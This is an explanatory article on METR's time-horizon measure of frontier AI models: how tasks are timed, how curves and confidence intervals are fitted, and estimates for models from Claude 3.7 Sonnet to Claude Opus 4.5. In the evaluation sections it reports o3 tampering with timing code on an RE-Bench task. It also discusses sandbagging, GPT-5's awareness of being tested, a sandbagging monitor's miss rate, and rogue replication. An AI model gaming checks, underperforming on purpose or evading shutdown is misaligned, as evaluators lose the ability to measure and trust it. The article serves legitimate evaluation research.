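# METR's time horizon estimates for frontier AI models, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 and the Codex models

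## What a time horizon is and how METR estimates it

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that measures what frontier models, the most capable AI models, can do on their own. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR has about 30 staff and began in 2023, when its founders left another AI safety non-profit. Private philanthropies provide most of its money. The large AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash, and in return METR helps test their models. Part of this testing is pre-deployment evaluation, in which a developer gives an outside body access to a model before its public release to look for dangerous capabilities while there is still time to act on the result. Many developers have committed to using such measurements to decide which safeguards a model needs.

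METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that a model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure because ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, become less useful as models improve. Once the best models solve nearly every problem in a benchmark, their scores no longer distinguish them, and a benchmark hard enough to do so is too hard for older models. Human working time puts old and new models on one scale. GPT-2, from 2019, has a horizon of about two seconds, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, has one of about an hour.

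What a one-hour time horizon means depends on the tasks, the people METR timed, how METR ran and scored the model, and the curve it fitted to the results.

### The tasks

METR runs every model on the same task suite, which it assembled from three sources. The table gives each source's size in the first suite and in the larger one METR adopted in January 2026.

| Source | Kind of task | Human time | Tasks, March 2025 | Tasks, January 2026 |
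|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | Software, machine learning, security and reasoning | 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering | 8 hours each | 7 | 5 |
| SWAA | Single steps of software work | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers most of the range. One of its easiest tasks is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia, which takes a person about a minute. Finding and fixing an error in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. In a task of just under an hour, the person or model works out the rules of a data conversion from example files before and after it, then writes a program that applies them. An eight-hour task is to make a financial backtesting program thirty times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor.

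RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning problems. One is to recover as much as possible of a language model's performance after part of its internal vocabulary table has been scrambled. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) consists of much smaller tasks. A typical one is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR wrote these tasks to measure older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fail practically everything in the other two collections.

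The larger suite has 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) later presented METR's next round of evaluations. That round adds tasks that would take humans far longer still and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

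The tasks in the suite differ from office work in several ways that Kwa and colleagues list: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few tasks limit a resource or penalize a single mistake, and the environment changes only when the model changes it. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks contrived and doubts that results on them reveal much about AI progress. That conclusion seems too strong, because artificial tasks can still show that one model does better than another on the same work. But the time horizon describes performance only on tasks like these, and careful statistics later in the procedure can't remove that limit.

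### Human task time

The length of a task is the time a skilled person new to the project takes to finish it. METR pays contractors to attempt the tasks and times them, generally giving them the same instructions and tools that the models get. The contractors earn a bonus for succeeding and another for being faster than their colleagues. On average, they have about five years of relevant experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100.

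METR then takes the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts, multiplying the *n* times together and taking the *n*th root. If one contractor needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. The geometric mean suits the data because completion times tend to differ by factors rather than by fixed amounts. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicts the models' success better than the ordinary mean does.

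METR set the times for some tasks differently. For 21 of the HCAST tasks in the first suite, it had no successful timed attempt, so a researcher estimated the length. The RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours, because contractors had eight hours to get the best score they could. For SWAA, METR timed its own staff with a purpose-built web page. Its usual set-up adds several seconds of overhead, which is too much for tasks that can take only two seconds.

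Witkin also objects that these times rest on a very small and biased sample of people. The sample is small. Contractors made 558 attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks of the first suite and succeeded in 286, or three or four successes for each task that has any (author's arithmetic). In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. A task labelled as six hours may therefore really be a two-hour task.

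Averaging over many tasks reduces this kind of noise but not bias. There are at least two biases here, and they have opposite effects.

METR excludes failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, because many contractors failed for lack of the right expertise or out of boredom, and the pay scheme encouraged them to abandon difficult tasks for more promising ones. But this also excludes a person who would have needed ten hours and gives up after three. With only the faster people left in the data, the estimated task length is too short, and so are the model time horizons based on it. Kwa and colleagues worry most about the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the web forum LessWrong, took failed attempts into account and got horizons 28 to 47% higher.

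The opposite bias comes from context, which an experienced employee already has and an outsider has to find out. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories on a handful of real repairs. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took the maintainer five minutes and the contractor 81. The models performed roughly as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. So a two-hour task in METR's sense is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and someone who already knows the code may need a small fraction of that.

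There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Anyone applying a "two hours" figure from METR's chart to a particular workplace should allow for at least that much error.

### Running and scoring the model

A language model only produces text. To let it work on a task, METR places it in a scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and runs it step by step. For most models, Kwa and colleagues used a simple scaffold that provides Python and a command line. The model writes a command, and the scaffold executes it and returns the output, until the model submits an answer or reaches its limit. A more elaborate scaffold, Triframe, has the model propose six commands at every step and rate each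 twice, then executes the one with the highest average rating.

The choice of scaffold matters because a model can do better in one than in another. METR chooses the scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to ability using a small set of practice tasks, which it keeps separate from the tasks that count toward its estimate.

Each attempt also has a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write before the scaffold stops it. Tokens are the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes. If METR set the budget too low, some attempts that would have succeeded with more tokens would fail. This was not a concern for most models in the 2025 paper, because their success rates levelled off far below the limit. METR still checks this for each new model.

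Because models do not behave the same way every time, Kwa and colleagues ran each one about eight times on each task. METR now does six runs per task, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its estimates up to date. That makes roughly a thousand runs per model. In theory these take a day, but in practice something breaks, and the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

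A program scores each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a threshold for success. On HCAST, this is the target that the human contractors also had to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours. Human reviewers then check the runs METR has flagged as possible cheating and may change the score.

The pass mark affects the estimated horizon considerably. When Kwa and colleagues used the graded scores from the same runs directly, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about an hour to nearly two hours. They seem right to regard the higher figure as an overstatement, because it is easier to get half marks on average than to match a human half the time.

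### The curve

METR now has two numbers for each task: the human time, and the share of runs in which the model succeeded. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S. The formula is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability that the model succeeds at a task, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as *t*. The slope *β* (beta) determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function *σ* (sigma) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, ln is the natural logarithm, and *e* is its base, about 2.718.

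When a task's human time equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is *σ*(0), or one half, which is why *h* is called the 50% time horizon. The logarithms also make equal ratios equal steps, so going from five minutes to ten counts the same as going from four hours to eight.

METR chooses *h* and *β* by maximum likelihood, which means it picks the pair of values that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. It fits each model separately, so adding a new model does not change the estimates for the old ones. Tasks come in families of similar tasks, such as creating crossword puzzles of various sizes. METR gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√*n*, so a family of sixteen counts as much as four unrelated tasks. It then repeats the fit on resampled data to get a confidence interval for the estimate.

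The method comes from educational testing, where item response theory uses a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty to predict whether the pupil will answer correctly. The theory estimates difficulty from the pupils' answers. Kwa and colleagues instead set each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the time people take to complete it. This lets them express a model's ability in minutes, but it assumes that tasks that take people longer are generally harder for models.

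The same curve yields a horizon for any other success rate. The task length *t*ₚ at which the predicted success rate equals *p* is

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With *p* = 0.8 this is the 80% horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which METR publishes next to the 50% one.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 162 minutes and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. (All arithmetic in this example is the author's.) The two figures fix the slope:

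$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(162/30)} = \frac{1.386}{1.686} \approx 0.82$$

For a task of eight hours, or 480 minutes, the difference ln 162 − ln 480 is −1.09. Multiplying this by the slope gives −0.89, and *σ*(−0.89) is about 0.29, so the curve predicts that the model will succeed in 29% of its attempts. For a five-minute task, the same steps give 95%.

In this example, the model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at any length. The model has an even chance of completing a task that is two hours and 42 minutes long. It still succeeds in more than a quarter of its attempts at tasks three times as long, and it fails 5% of five-minute tasks.

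The 50% horizon also leaves out how sharply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical rival with the same 50% horizon of 162 minutes but an 80% horizon of an hour would have a slope of about 1.4. It would succeed at 99% of five-minute tasks but only 18% of eight-hour tasks. The two models would look equal on a chart of 50% horizons, but the rival would clearly be better for someone who wants small jobs done dependably, and the other model would be better for someone who wants an occasional success at a large job.

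METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it lacks the data to estimate one. The formula can produce a number, which for the first model in the example is about 36 seconds. But the first suite contains no tasks between SWAA's upper limit of 30 seconds and HCAST's lower limit of one minute, so that number would come from the assumed shape of the curve and not from anything the model did. METR says that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could spoil the result. Gary Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI and that a chart of 50% success does not address it. He is right that the 50% horizon does not measure high reliability, but changing the formula would not supply the missing data.

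### What the figure does not mean

People often misread METR's chart, sometimes understandably. MIT Technology Review attributes this to the complexity of the measures behind the chart, according to Newsroom America.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, not to how long the model works. When an AI agent (a model together with its scaffold) completes a task, it is typically several times faster than a person, partly because it writes code in one go and has less to look up. METR also does not count a series of short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish within an hour.

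A model's time horizon is the point where the fitted curve crosses 50%, not the length of the longest task it can complete. The model in the worked example completes many tasks well beyond its horizon and fails some far below it. *METR Time Horizons*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, wrongly states that a model's figure depends on the "longest task that the model can complete", but later describes the method correctly.

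A model with an eight-hour horizon cannot take over every job with an eight-hour day. Eight hours is how long the tasks would take a newcomer without context, the tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Marcus gives the example that a model with a two-hour horizon on software tasks might not be able to watch a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discuss the plot sensibly.

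The 50% describes a model's overall success rate on tasks of a given length, not its chance of succeeding at each one. METR has published a breakdown for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which has a horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

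If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each run of every one of these tasks, it would succeed in all six runs on only one task in 64 (author's arithmetic), but it did so on one in three. The 50% therefore mostly reflects a mixture of tasks that GPT-5 can do and tasks that it cannot, which take people equally long. Someone who sees GPT-5 fail at a two-hour task of their own can't count on a second attempt succeeding. The estimate also depends on which tasks METR selected. If some tasks in the solvable third were replaced with others of the same human length from the unsolvable third, the horizon would fall, even though the model had not changed.

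The doubling time is how long it takes for the horizon of the best models to double as new models are released. METR estimates it by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of these models' horizons against their release dates. The doubling time depends only on the line's slope, so an error that multiplied every horizon by the same factor would not change it.

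## The estimates in METR's 2025 evaluations: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

Between April and November 2025, METR reported on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its estimates of the 50% time horizon rose from just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to two hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists all four evaluations as partnerships with the developer, whereas METR tested the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models without any company's involvement.

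METR ran these evaluations to find out whether a model, or a slightly better successor, could do serious harm by acting on its own, and the time horizon was one of several pieces of evidence. A rough upper limit is often enough for that purpose. Ranking the models and measuring the gaps between them, which was not METR's aim, requires much more precise estimates.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at around 50 minutes, in the March paper that introduced the metric. In a separate report on April 4, METR estimated it at about 55 minutes. A January 2026 table of METR's estimates on the original 170 tasks lists 56 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 28 to 94 minutes.

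The differences between 50, 55 and 56 minutes hardly matter when the interval is this wide. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have an even chance at tasks that take a person half an hour if the lower end is right, or 94 minutes if the upper end is, which is also METR's central estimate for o3. "About an hour" is as precise as anyone should be about this model, and even that suggests more certainty than METR has.

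### o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on April 16, 2025, and METR published its report the same day. OpenAI summarized the report in the models' system card, which describes their tests and risks. METR worked on the evaluation for 15 days and tested earlier checkpoints, versions of the models saved before the released ones. OpenAI shared some of its own test results and some context to help interpret METR's results. METR estimated time horizons of about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini, scoring successful cheating as zero.

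OpenAI warned that these results were not directly comparable with METR's earlier ones, because METR had updated its tasks. The report used almost 200 tasks instead of the original 170. A time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it, so the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 55 minutes on the old suite and o3's 90 minutes on the new one may partly reflect the change in tasks.

METR therefore reran the new models on the original tasks for its long-term trend chart. On these tasks, o3 has a horizon of 94 minutes, with an interval of 48 to 165 minutes. Judging by this rerun, the updated suite made little difference to o3's estimate. On the same tasks, o3's horizon is about 1.7 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (author's arithmetic).

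METR also seems to have given o3 a larger token budget on HCAST, with 16 million tokens per attempt against two million for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude probably didn't run out of tokens often enough to make the comparison unfair, since the success rates of most models in the first paper levelled off far below their token limits.

The 80% horizon was much shorter. A discussion under posts by tdko on LessWrong puts it at about 20 minutes for o3.

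#### Why o3 did poorly on RE-Bench

METR's report also gave separate results for RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. On these tasks, o3 did worse than some other models, even though it had the longest time horizon METR had measured. Some readers wondered whether the time horizon was misleading or whether progress was about to stall.

The simplest explanation is that the RE-Bench result came from only five tasks. A bad result on one task can lower the average by up to a fifth of the scale, but it barely affects a curve that METR fits to almost 200 tasks. Cheating may have lowered the average further. In one RE-Bench task, the model has to speed up an operation on a graphics processor, and in 5 of 24 runs METR caught o3 tampering with the code that measured the speed. If those runs count as zero, o3 lost the middling scores it might have earned honestly.

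All RE-Bench tasks count as eight hours long. Given o3's 50% horizon of 94 minutes and 80% horizon of 20 minutes, the curve predicts a 19% chance of success on tasks of that length (author's arithmetic). So o3 can fail most RE-Bench tasks and still have the horizon METR reported. This shows that RE-Bench contributed little to o3's lead, but it doesn't explain why models with shorter horizons did better on those tasks.

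That lead came from HCAST. Both o3 and o4-mini solved some tasks that take people more than an hour and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost never solved. A few of these take people over four hours, and no model METR had tested before did well on them. So a general inability to do long tasks can't explain o3's weak RE-Bench result. One guess is that OpenAI had trained the models on problems that resemble HCAST tasks more than RE-Bench tasks.

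If that guess is right, o3's 94-minute horizon is a better measure of its ability at self-contained software problems than at open-ended research. Five tasks are too few to show that o3 was a worse research engineer than its predecessors, and the horizon doesn't show that it was a better one, because it depends mainly on other kinds of work. There was therefore little evidence of how well o3 could do AI research.

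#### METR's reading

METR found that o3 and o4-mini were more capable than other public models and exceeded its projections from earlier trends. It did not think o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but it stressed that testing a model after its training is complete gives little assurance.

One reason was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Sandbagging on METR's tasks would make a model's estimated time horizon too short, and more runs would not correct this. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but said it would not necessarily be visible there. Detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning.

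### GPT-5

METR got some of that access four months later, for its evaluation of GPT-5. The evaluation took three weeks, and METR published the results on August 7, 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. OpenAI said it gave METR all the key background information METR had asked for and, in some of the tests, the model's reasoning traces, which are the text a model generates as it works out what to do.

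METR's dashboard puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at around 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at 26 minutes. Two other sources give practically the same 50% horizon. The January 2026 table has 138 minutes, with an interval from 68 to 281, and OpenAI's system card has 135 minutes, with an interval from 65 to 270. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about one and a half times o3's on the same tasks (author's arithmetic), which METR considered consistent with the long-term trend.

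A time horizon estimate can also be too short because the tasks are too easy. If a model fails only on faulty tasks, the curve reflects those faults. METR therefore examined GPT-5's failures and found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved and where the model was clearly at fault. These few tasks showed that a stronger model could still have scored higher, though METR already thought GPT-5 might be getting close to the limit of what the tasks could measure.

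METR used a program based on o4-mini to check 789 of GPT-5's runs for sandbagging, and it found no clear evidence. Human readers found that GPT-5 sometimes reasons about being tested, and even changes its approach depending on the kind of test it thinks it is in. In one trace it correctly recognized the RE-Bench task with the scrambled vocabulary table and named METR. In others it guessed the wrong test or organization. This awareness isn't itself sandbagging, but a model would need it to deliberately underperform only on tests.

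METR also sent OpenAI a list of questions about things that could make its results misleading. OpenAI answered that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR says these answers raised its confidence in the measurements. The answers make the time horizon more credible only to the extent that one believes OpenAI, since an outsider can't check most of them.

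From all this METR tentatively drew four conclusions:

- GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast.
- It was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers about its abilities in any significant, strategic way, or to sabotage further AI development.
- It was unlikely to be capable of "rogue replication", in which a model obtains the resources it needs to run, keeps them and evades attempts to shut it down.
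- All of this would probably remain true after some further progress, up to an improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

The time horizon is mainly relevant to whether a model could speed up research or replicate on its own as a rogue system. A model that fails half of all two-hour software tasks and a fifth of 26-minute ones seems far from capable of either. That holds whether the true horizon is one hour or four and a half, so the wide interval weakens the argument little. The conclusion about deception depends much more on the reasoning traces and OpenAI's answers, because a model that could deceive its testers could also make its horizon look reassuringly short.

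METR included the allowance for further progress because its evaluation came late. A developer can use a model internally, or have it stolen, well before public release. If METR had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed when METR first got access. A finding that also covers the next model is more useful but harder to support, because the time horizon has to show both that GPT-5 is harmless by a margin and that the next model will stay within that margin.

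### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR next evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. It published its report on November 19, 2025, after a two-week evaluation during which the model changed more than once.

OpenAI gave METR an early checkpoint on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 11 it told METR to treat the second as final. The next day it said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR collected its results after this notice, except those it identifies as coming from an early checkpoint. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14, two days after the notice. It therefore produced the main estimate no more than a week before publication.

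This doesn't make the estimate wrong, since the runs take only about a day if nothing breaks, but it left METR less time to examine them. For example, when METR looked for failures caused by broken tasks, it reviewed runs of an earlier checkpoint, so some of the checks that support the published figure concern a slightly different model.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. Both sides informally understood that this review was meant to check for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. OpenAI could still have legally blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR advises against treating the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

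#### The estimate

METR used the original task suite. It gives the total as 170 tasks but counts only 90 from HCAST, seven fewer than the suite first had. This model's 50% horizon was two hours and 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to five hours and 50 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 30 minutes, with an interval from 9 to 80 minutes. The worked example above uses these two horizons, so its predictions apply to this model.

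METR gave the model a budget of 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest it had used. The budget was this large partly because OpenAI's interface for this model had no setting for requesting several alternative replies at once, so METR's scaffold used more tokens per action. To check whether the budget was large enough, METR calculated the horizon at smaller budgets, counting runs still unfinished at each limit as failures. The horizon rose only modestly beyond five million tokens, so an even larger budget would probably have changed little, at least with this scaffold.

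GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon is 25 minutes (18%) longer than GPT-5's, and its 80% horizon is about 15% longer (author's arithmetic). Both increases are small compared with the confidence intervals. The comparison is more reliable than the overlap of those intervals suggests, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and is shared by both models. An increase of 25 minutes would still be weak evidence of progress by itself, but METR also considered its staff's impressions of the model, other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and two large projects, all of which pointed to a mild improvement over GPT-5.

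#### Two projects of more than 20 hours

METR had people score these two projects by hand. One was a program that tells the user when and where to go stargazing, and the other was a text-based adventure game built from a written specification. METR estimates that each would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, far longer than most tasks in the suite. The final model made two attempts at each project and an early checkpoint made three, and all ten attempts failed. GPT-5 had also failed at both projects, but the new model made notably more progress than GPT-5 in one attempt at the stargazing program.

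Ten failures out of ten don't prove that the model can't do work on this scale. (The arithmetic in this paragraph is this report's, not METR's.) With the published horizons, the curve predicts a 16% chance of success on a 20-hour task. If each attempt had that chance independently of the others, all ten would fail about 17% of the time. If the model's true horizon were five hours and 50 minutes, the top of METR's interval, and the slope of the curve stayed the same, the chance of success would be 27% and all ten would fail about 5% of the time. The failures are therefore some evidence against a horizon that long.

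The attempts are not independent, though. On about two thirds of tasks around two hours long, GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed. If the new model behaves like this on the projects, five attempts at one project provide little more evidence than a single attempt. The evidence would then amount to two failures, which a model at the top of the interval would produce more than half the time. The results are consistent with METR's estimate, but also with a considerably higher one. To learn more about tasks of this length, METR would need more projects, since more attempts at these two would not help much.

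#### METR's reading

METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5. The 18% increase was well within the margin METR had allowed in August, when it said its conclusions would still hold after another step as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR has since stopped defining the margin this way because it is circular. Nobody can tell whether a new model falls within the margin until someone has measured its improvement. In the new report, METR instead considered what OpenAI might develop in the following six months, and it judged the risk to be low for that period too, provided that progress stayed on trend.

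The report covers research automation and rogue replication, but not the broader question of whether a model might sabotage work inside an AI company, which METR had considered for GPT-5. METR had found it hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to include and thought a convincing answer might require much closer cooperation with the developer.

METR's search for sandbagging was also smaller this time. It examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning from two checkpoints. Only 31 came from RE-Bench and none from the rest of the suite, while the other 50 came from tests of whether a model misbehaves. An automated monitor flagged seven runs, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. The same monitor had earlier caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it would miss some real ones. METR admits that this evidence is weak. Its better argument is that the estimate agrees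 with other benchmarks and with what OpenAI expected from the computing power it had used, so a sandbagging model would have had to underperform consistently across all of them.

### Other models and the 2025 table

METR also estimated horizons for models that were already public, without a separate report on each. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4 was 86 minutes, a little below o3's. The estimates for xAI's Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 were 109 and 114 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first estimated at 113 minutes, which LessWrong user tdko noted was slightly behind GPT-5. Another user replied by contrasting this with Anthropic's claim that the model could work on software continuously for 30 hours. The two figures are compatible because a time horizon does not measure how long a model works, but the reply is right that 30 hours of activity means little if the model can't reliably finish a two-hour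 task.

In December, Claude Opus 4.5 overtook these models with an estimate of four hours and 49 minutes. The interval ran from an hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes, and METR (2026) later wrote, in a note on the limits of the measure, that "we mean those error bars". The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* points out that the model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models'.

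Claude Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but a slightly shorter 80% horizon. The two fitted curves cross at a task length of about 39 minutes (author's arithmetic). GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has the higher predicted success rate on tasks shorter than that, and Claude Opus 4.5 has the higher rate on longer ones, by a margin that at first grows with task length. The exact crossing point means little because the interval around one of the 80% horizons runs from 9 to 80 minutes.

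The table gives all times in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets where METR or OpenAI published them. The fourth column comes from METR's January 2026 table for the original tasks. Its values for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are about ten minutes higher than those first published, which is a small change compared with the intervals. A dash means the sources discussed here give no figure.

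| Model | Published or added by METR in 2025 | First published 50% horizon | 50% horizon, January 2026 table | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 4 | about 50 | 56 (28–94) | – |
| o4-mini | April 16 | about 75 | – | – |
| o3 | April 16 | about 90 | 94 (48–165) | about 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | by August | – | 86 (44–144) | about 20 |
| Grok 4 | July 20 | – | 109 (48–235) | – |
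| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 6 | – | 114 (56–215) | – |
| GPT-5 | August 7 | about 137 (65–270) | 138 (68–281) | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 30 | 113 | 122 (59–252) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 19 | 162 (75–350) | 173 (81–411) | about 30 (9–80) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 19 | 289 (109–1,225) | 289 (110–1,268) | 27 |

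## How wide the confidence intervals are, and why

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original task suite runs from under two hours to more than 21. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the 2025 paper's main authors, says it is unclear whether the model's true horizon is three and a half hours or six and a half. Most of this uncertainty comes from the tasks. METR estimates it by calculating how much the result would change if the suite contained a different selection of similar tasks.

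### The bootstrap

METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap creates new data sets by drawing at random from the original data with replacement, so some items come up several times and others not at all. METR's version is hierarchical because it draws at three levels:

1. Draw task families at random until there are as many as in the original suite.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks in the same way.
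3. For each drawn task, draw from the model's runs in the same way.
4. Fit the logistic curve to the result and record the 50% horizon.
5. Repeat many times, then discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the recorded horizons. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

Kwa and colleagues repeated the procedure 10,000 times.

A toy suite of four tasks shows how much the draw can matter. (The example and its arithmetic are the author's.) Each task is its own family, and a model has made six runs at each. It succeeded in all six runs at a 15-minute task and at a one-hour task, in three runs at a four-hour task, and in none at a 16-hour task. Fixing the slope *β* at 1 keeps the calculation short, because the curve then reduces to *p* = *h*/(*h* + *t*). The best-fitting *h* is the one that makes the predicted success rates add up to the observed ones. With times in hours, this means

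$$\frac{h}{h+0.25}+\frac{h}{h+1}+\frac{h}{h+4}+\frac{h}{h+16} = 1+1+0.5+0$$

which gives a horizon of about 4.4 hours. Other draws of four tasks give very different results:

| Tasks drawn | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Each task once | 4.4 hours |
| 15 minutes, 4 hours, 16 hours twice | 2.2 hours |
| 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours twice | 5.8 hours |
| 15 minutes twice, 1 hour twice | no upper limit |

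Drawing the 16-hour task twice and leaving out the one-hour task halves the horizon. In the last row the model succeeds at every task, so a longer horizon always fits better and the calculation never converges. About 6% of draws (one in 16) contain neither of the two longer tasks. The procedure discards only the top 2.5%, so the 95% interval for this toy suite has no upper limit.

Redrawing the runs also affects the estimate in the toy suite. Four successes at the four-hour task instead of three would raise the horizon from 4.4 to 5.8 hours. Redrawing runs has less effect in METR's suite, because models often succeed or fail in every run at a task, as GPT-5 did on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon, and redrawing six identical results changes nothing. METR notes that its intervals therefore overstate how much the estimate would vary if it ran the same model on the same tasks again.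 For the same reason, running a model 60 times per task instead of six would hardly narrow the intervals.

### Why the upper end stretches

METR's confidence intervals have typically extended by a factor of about two above and below the estimate. They become lopsided as models approach the limit of the task suite. This table converts the intervals in METR's January 2026 table for the original tasks to factors (author's arithmetic).

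| Model | 50% horizon, minutes | Estimate divided by lower end | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| o3 | 94 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 2.6 | 4.4 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed most of the longer tasks, so nearly every resample included enough failures to keep its estimated horizon short. Claude Opus 4.5 failed fewer of them, and the original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. When a resample leaves out several of Opus 4.5's failures, the fitted curve falls slowly and crosses 50% at a much longer task length. No task is longer than 30 hours, so there are no results beyond that length to limit the estimate.

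If a model fails in too few task families, its confidence interval can have no upper end. As a rough example, if a suite has 80 families and a model fails in only three, about 5% of redraws would contain no failures, which is enough to remove the upper end. With four such families, the share drops below 2% (author's arithmetic). Real models also fail some short tasks, so METR's procedure usually gives a finite but very large upper end. Adding long tasks in January 2026 brought Claude Opus 4.5's upper end down to 2.3 times the estimate, but later models soon had intervals that reached days.

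### Too few tasks in the range that matters

Shashwat Goel, in *How to game the METR plot* (2025), counted only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models' horizons lay for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours and at none of the six between two and four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. These failures pulled the fitted curve below the model's actual success rate on shorter tasks, so its horizon was 59 minutes even though it did well on 90-minute tasks. Goel suspects that Anthropic had avoided training its models in hacking.

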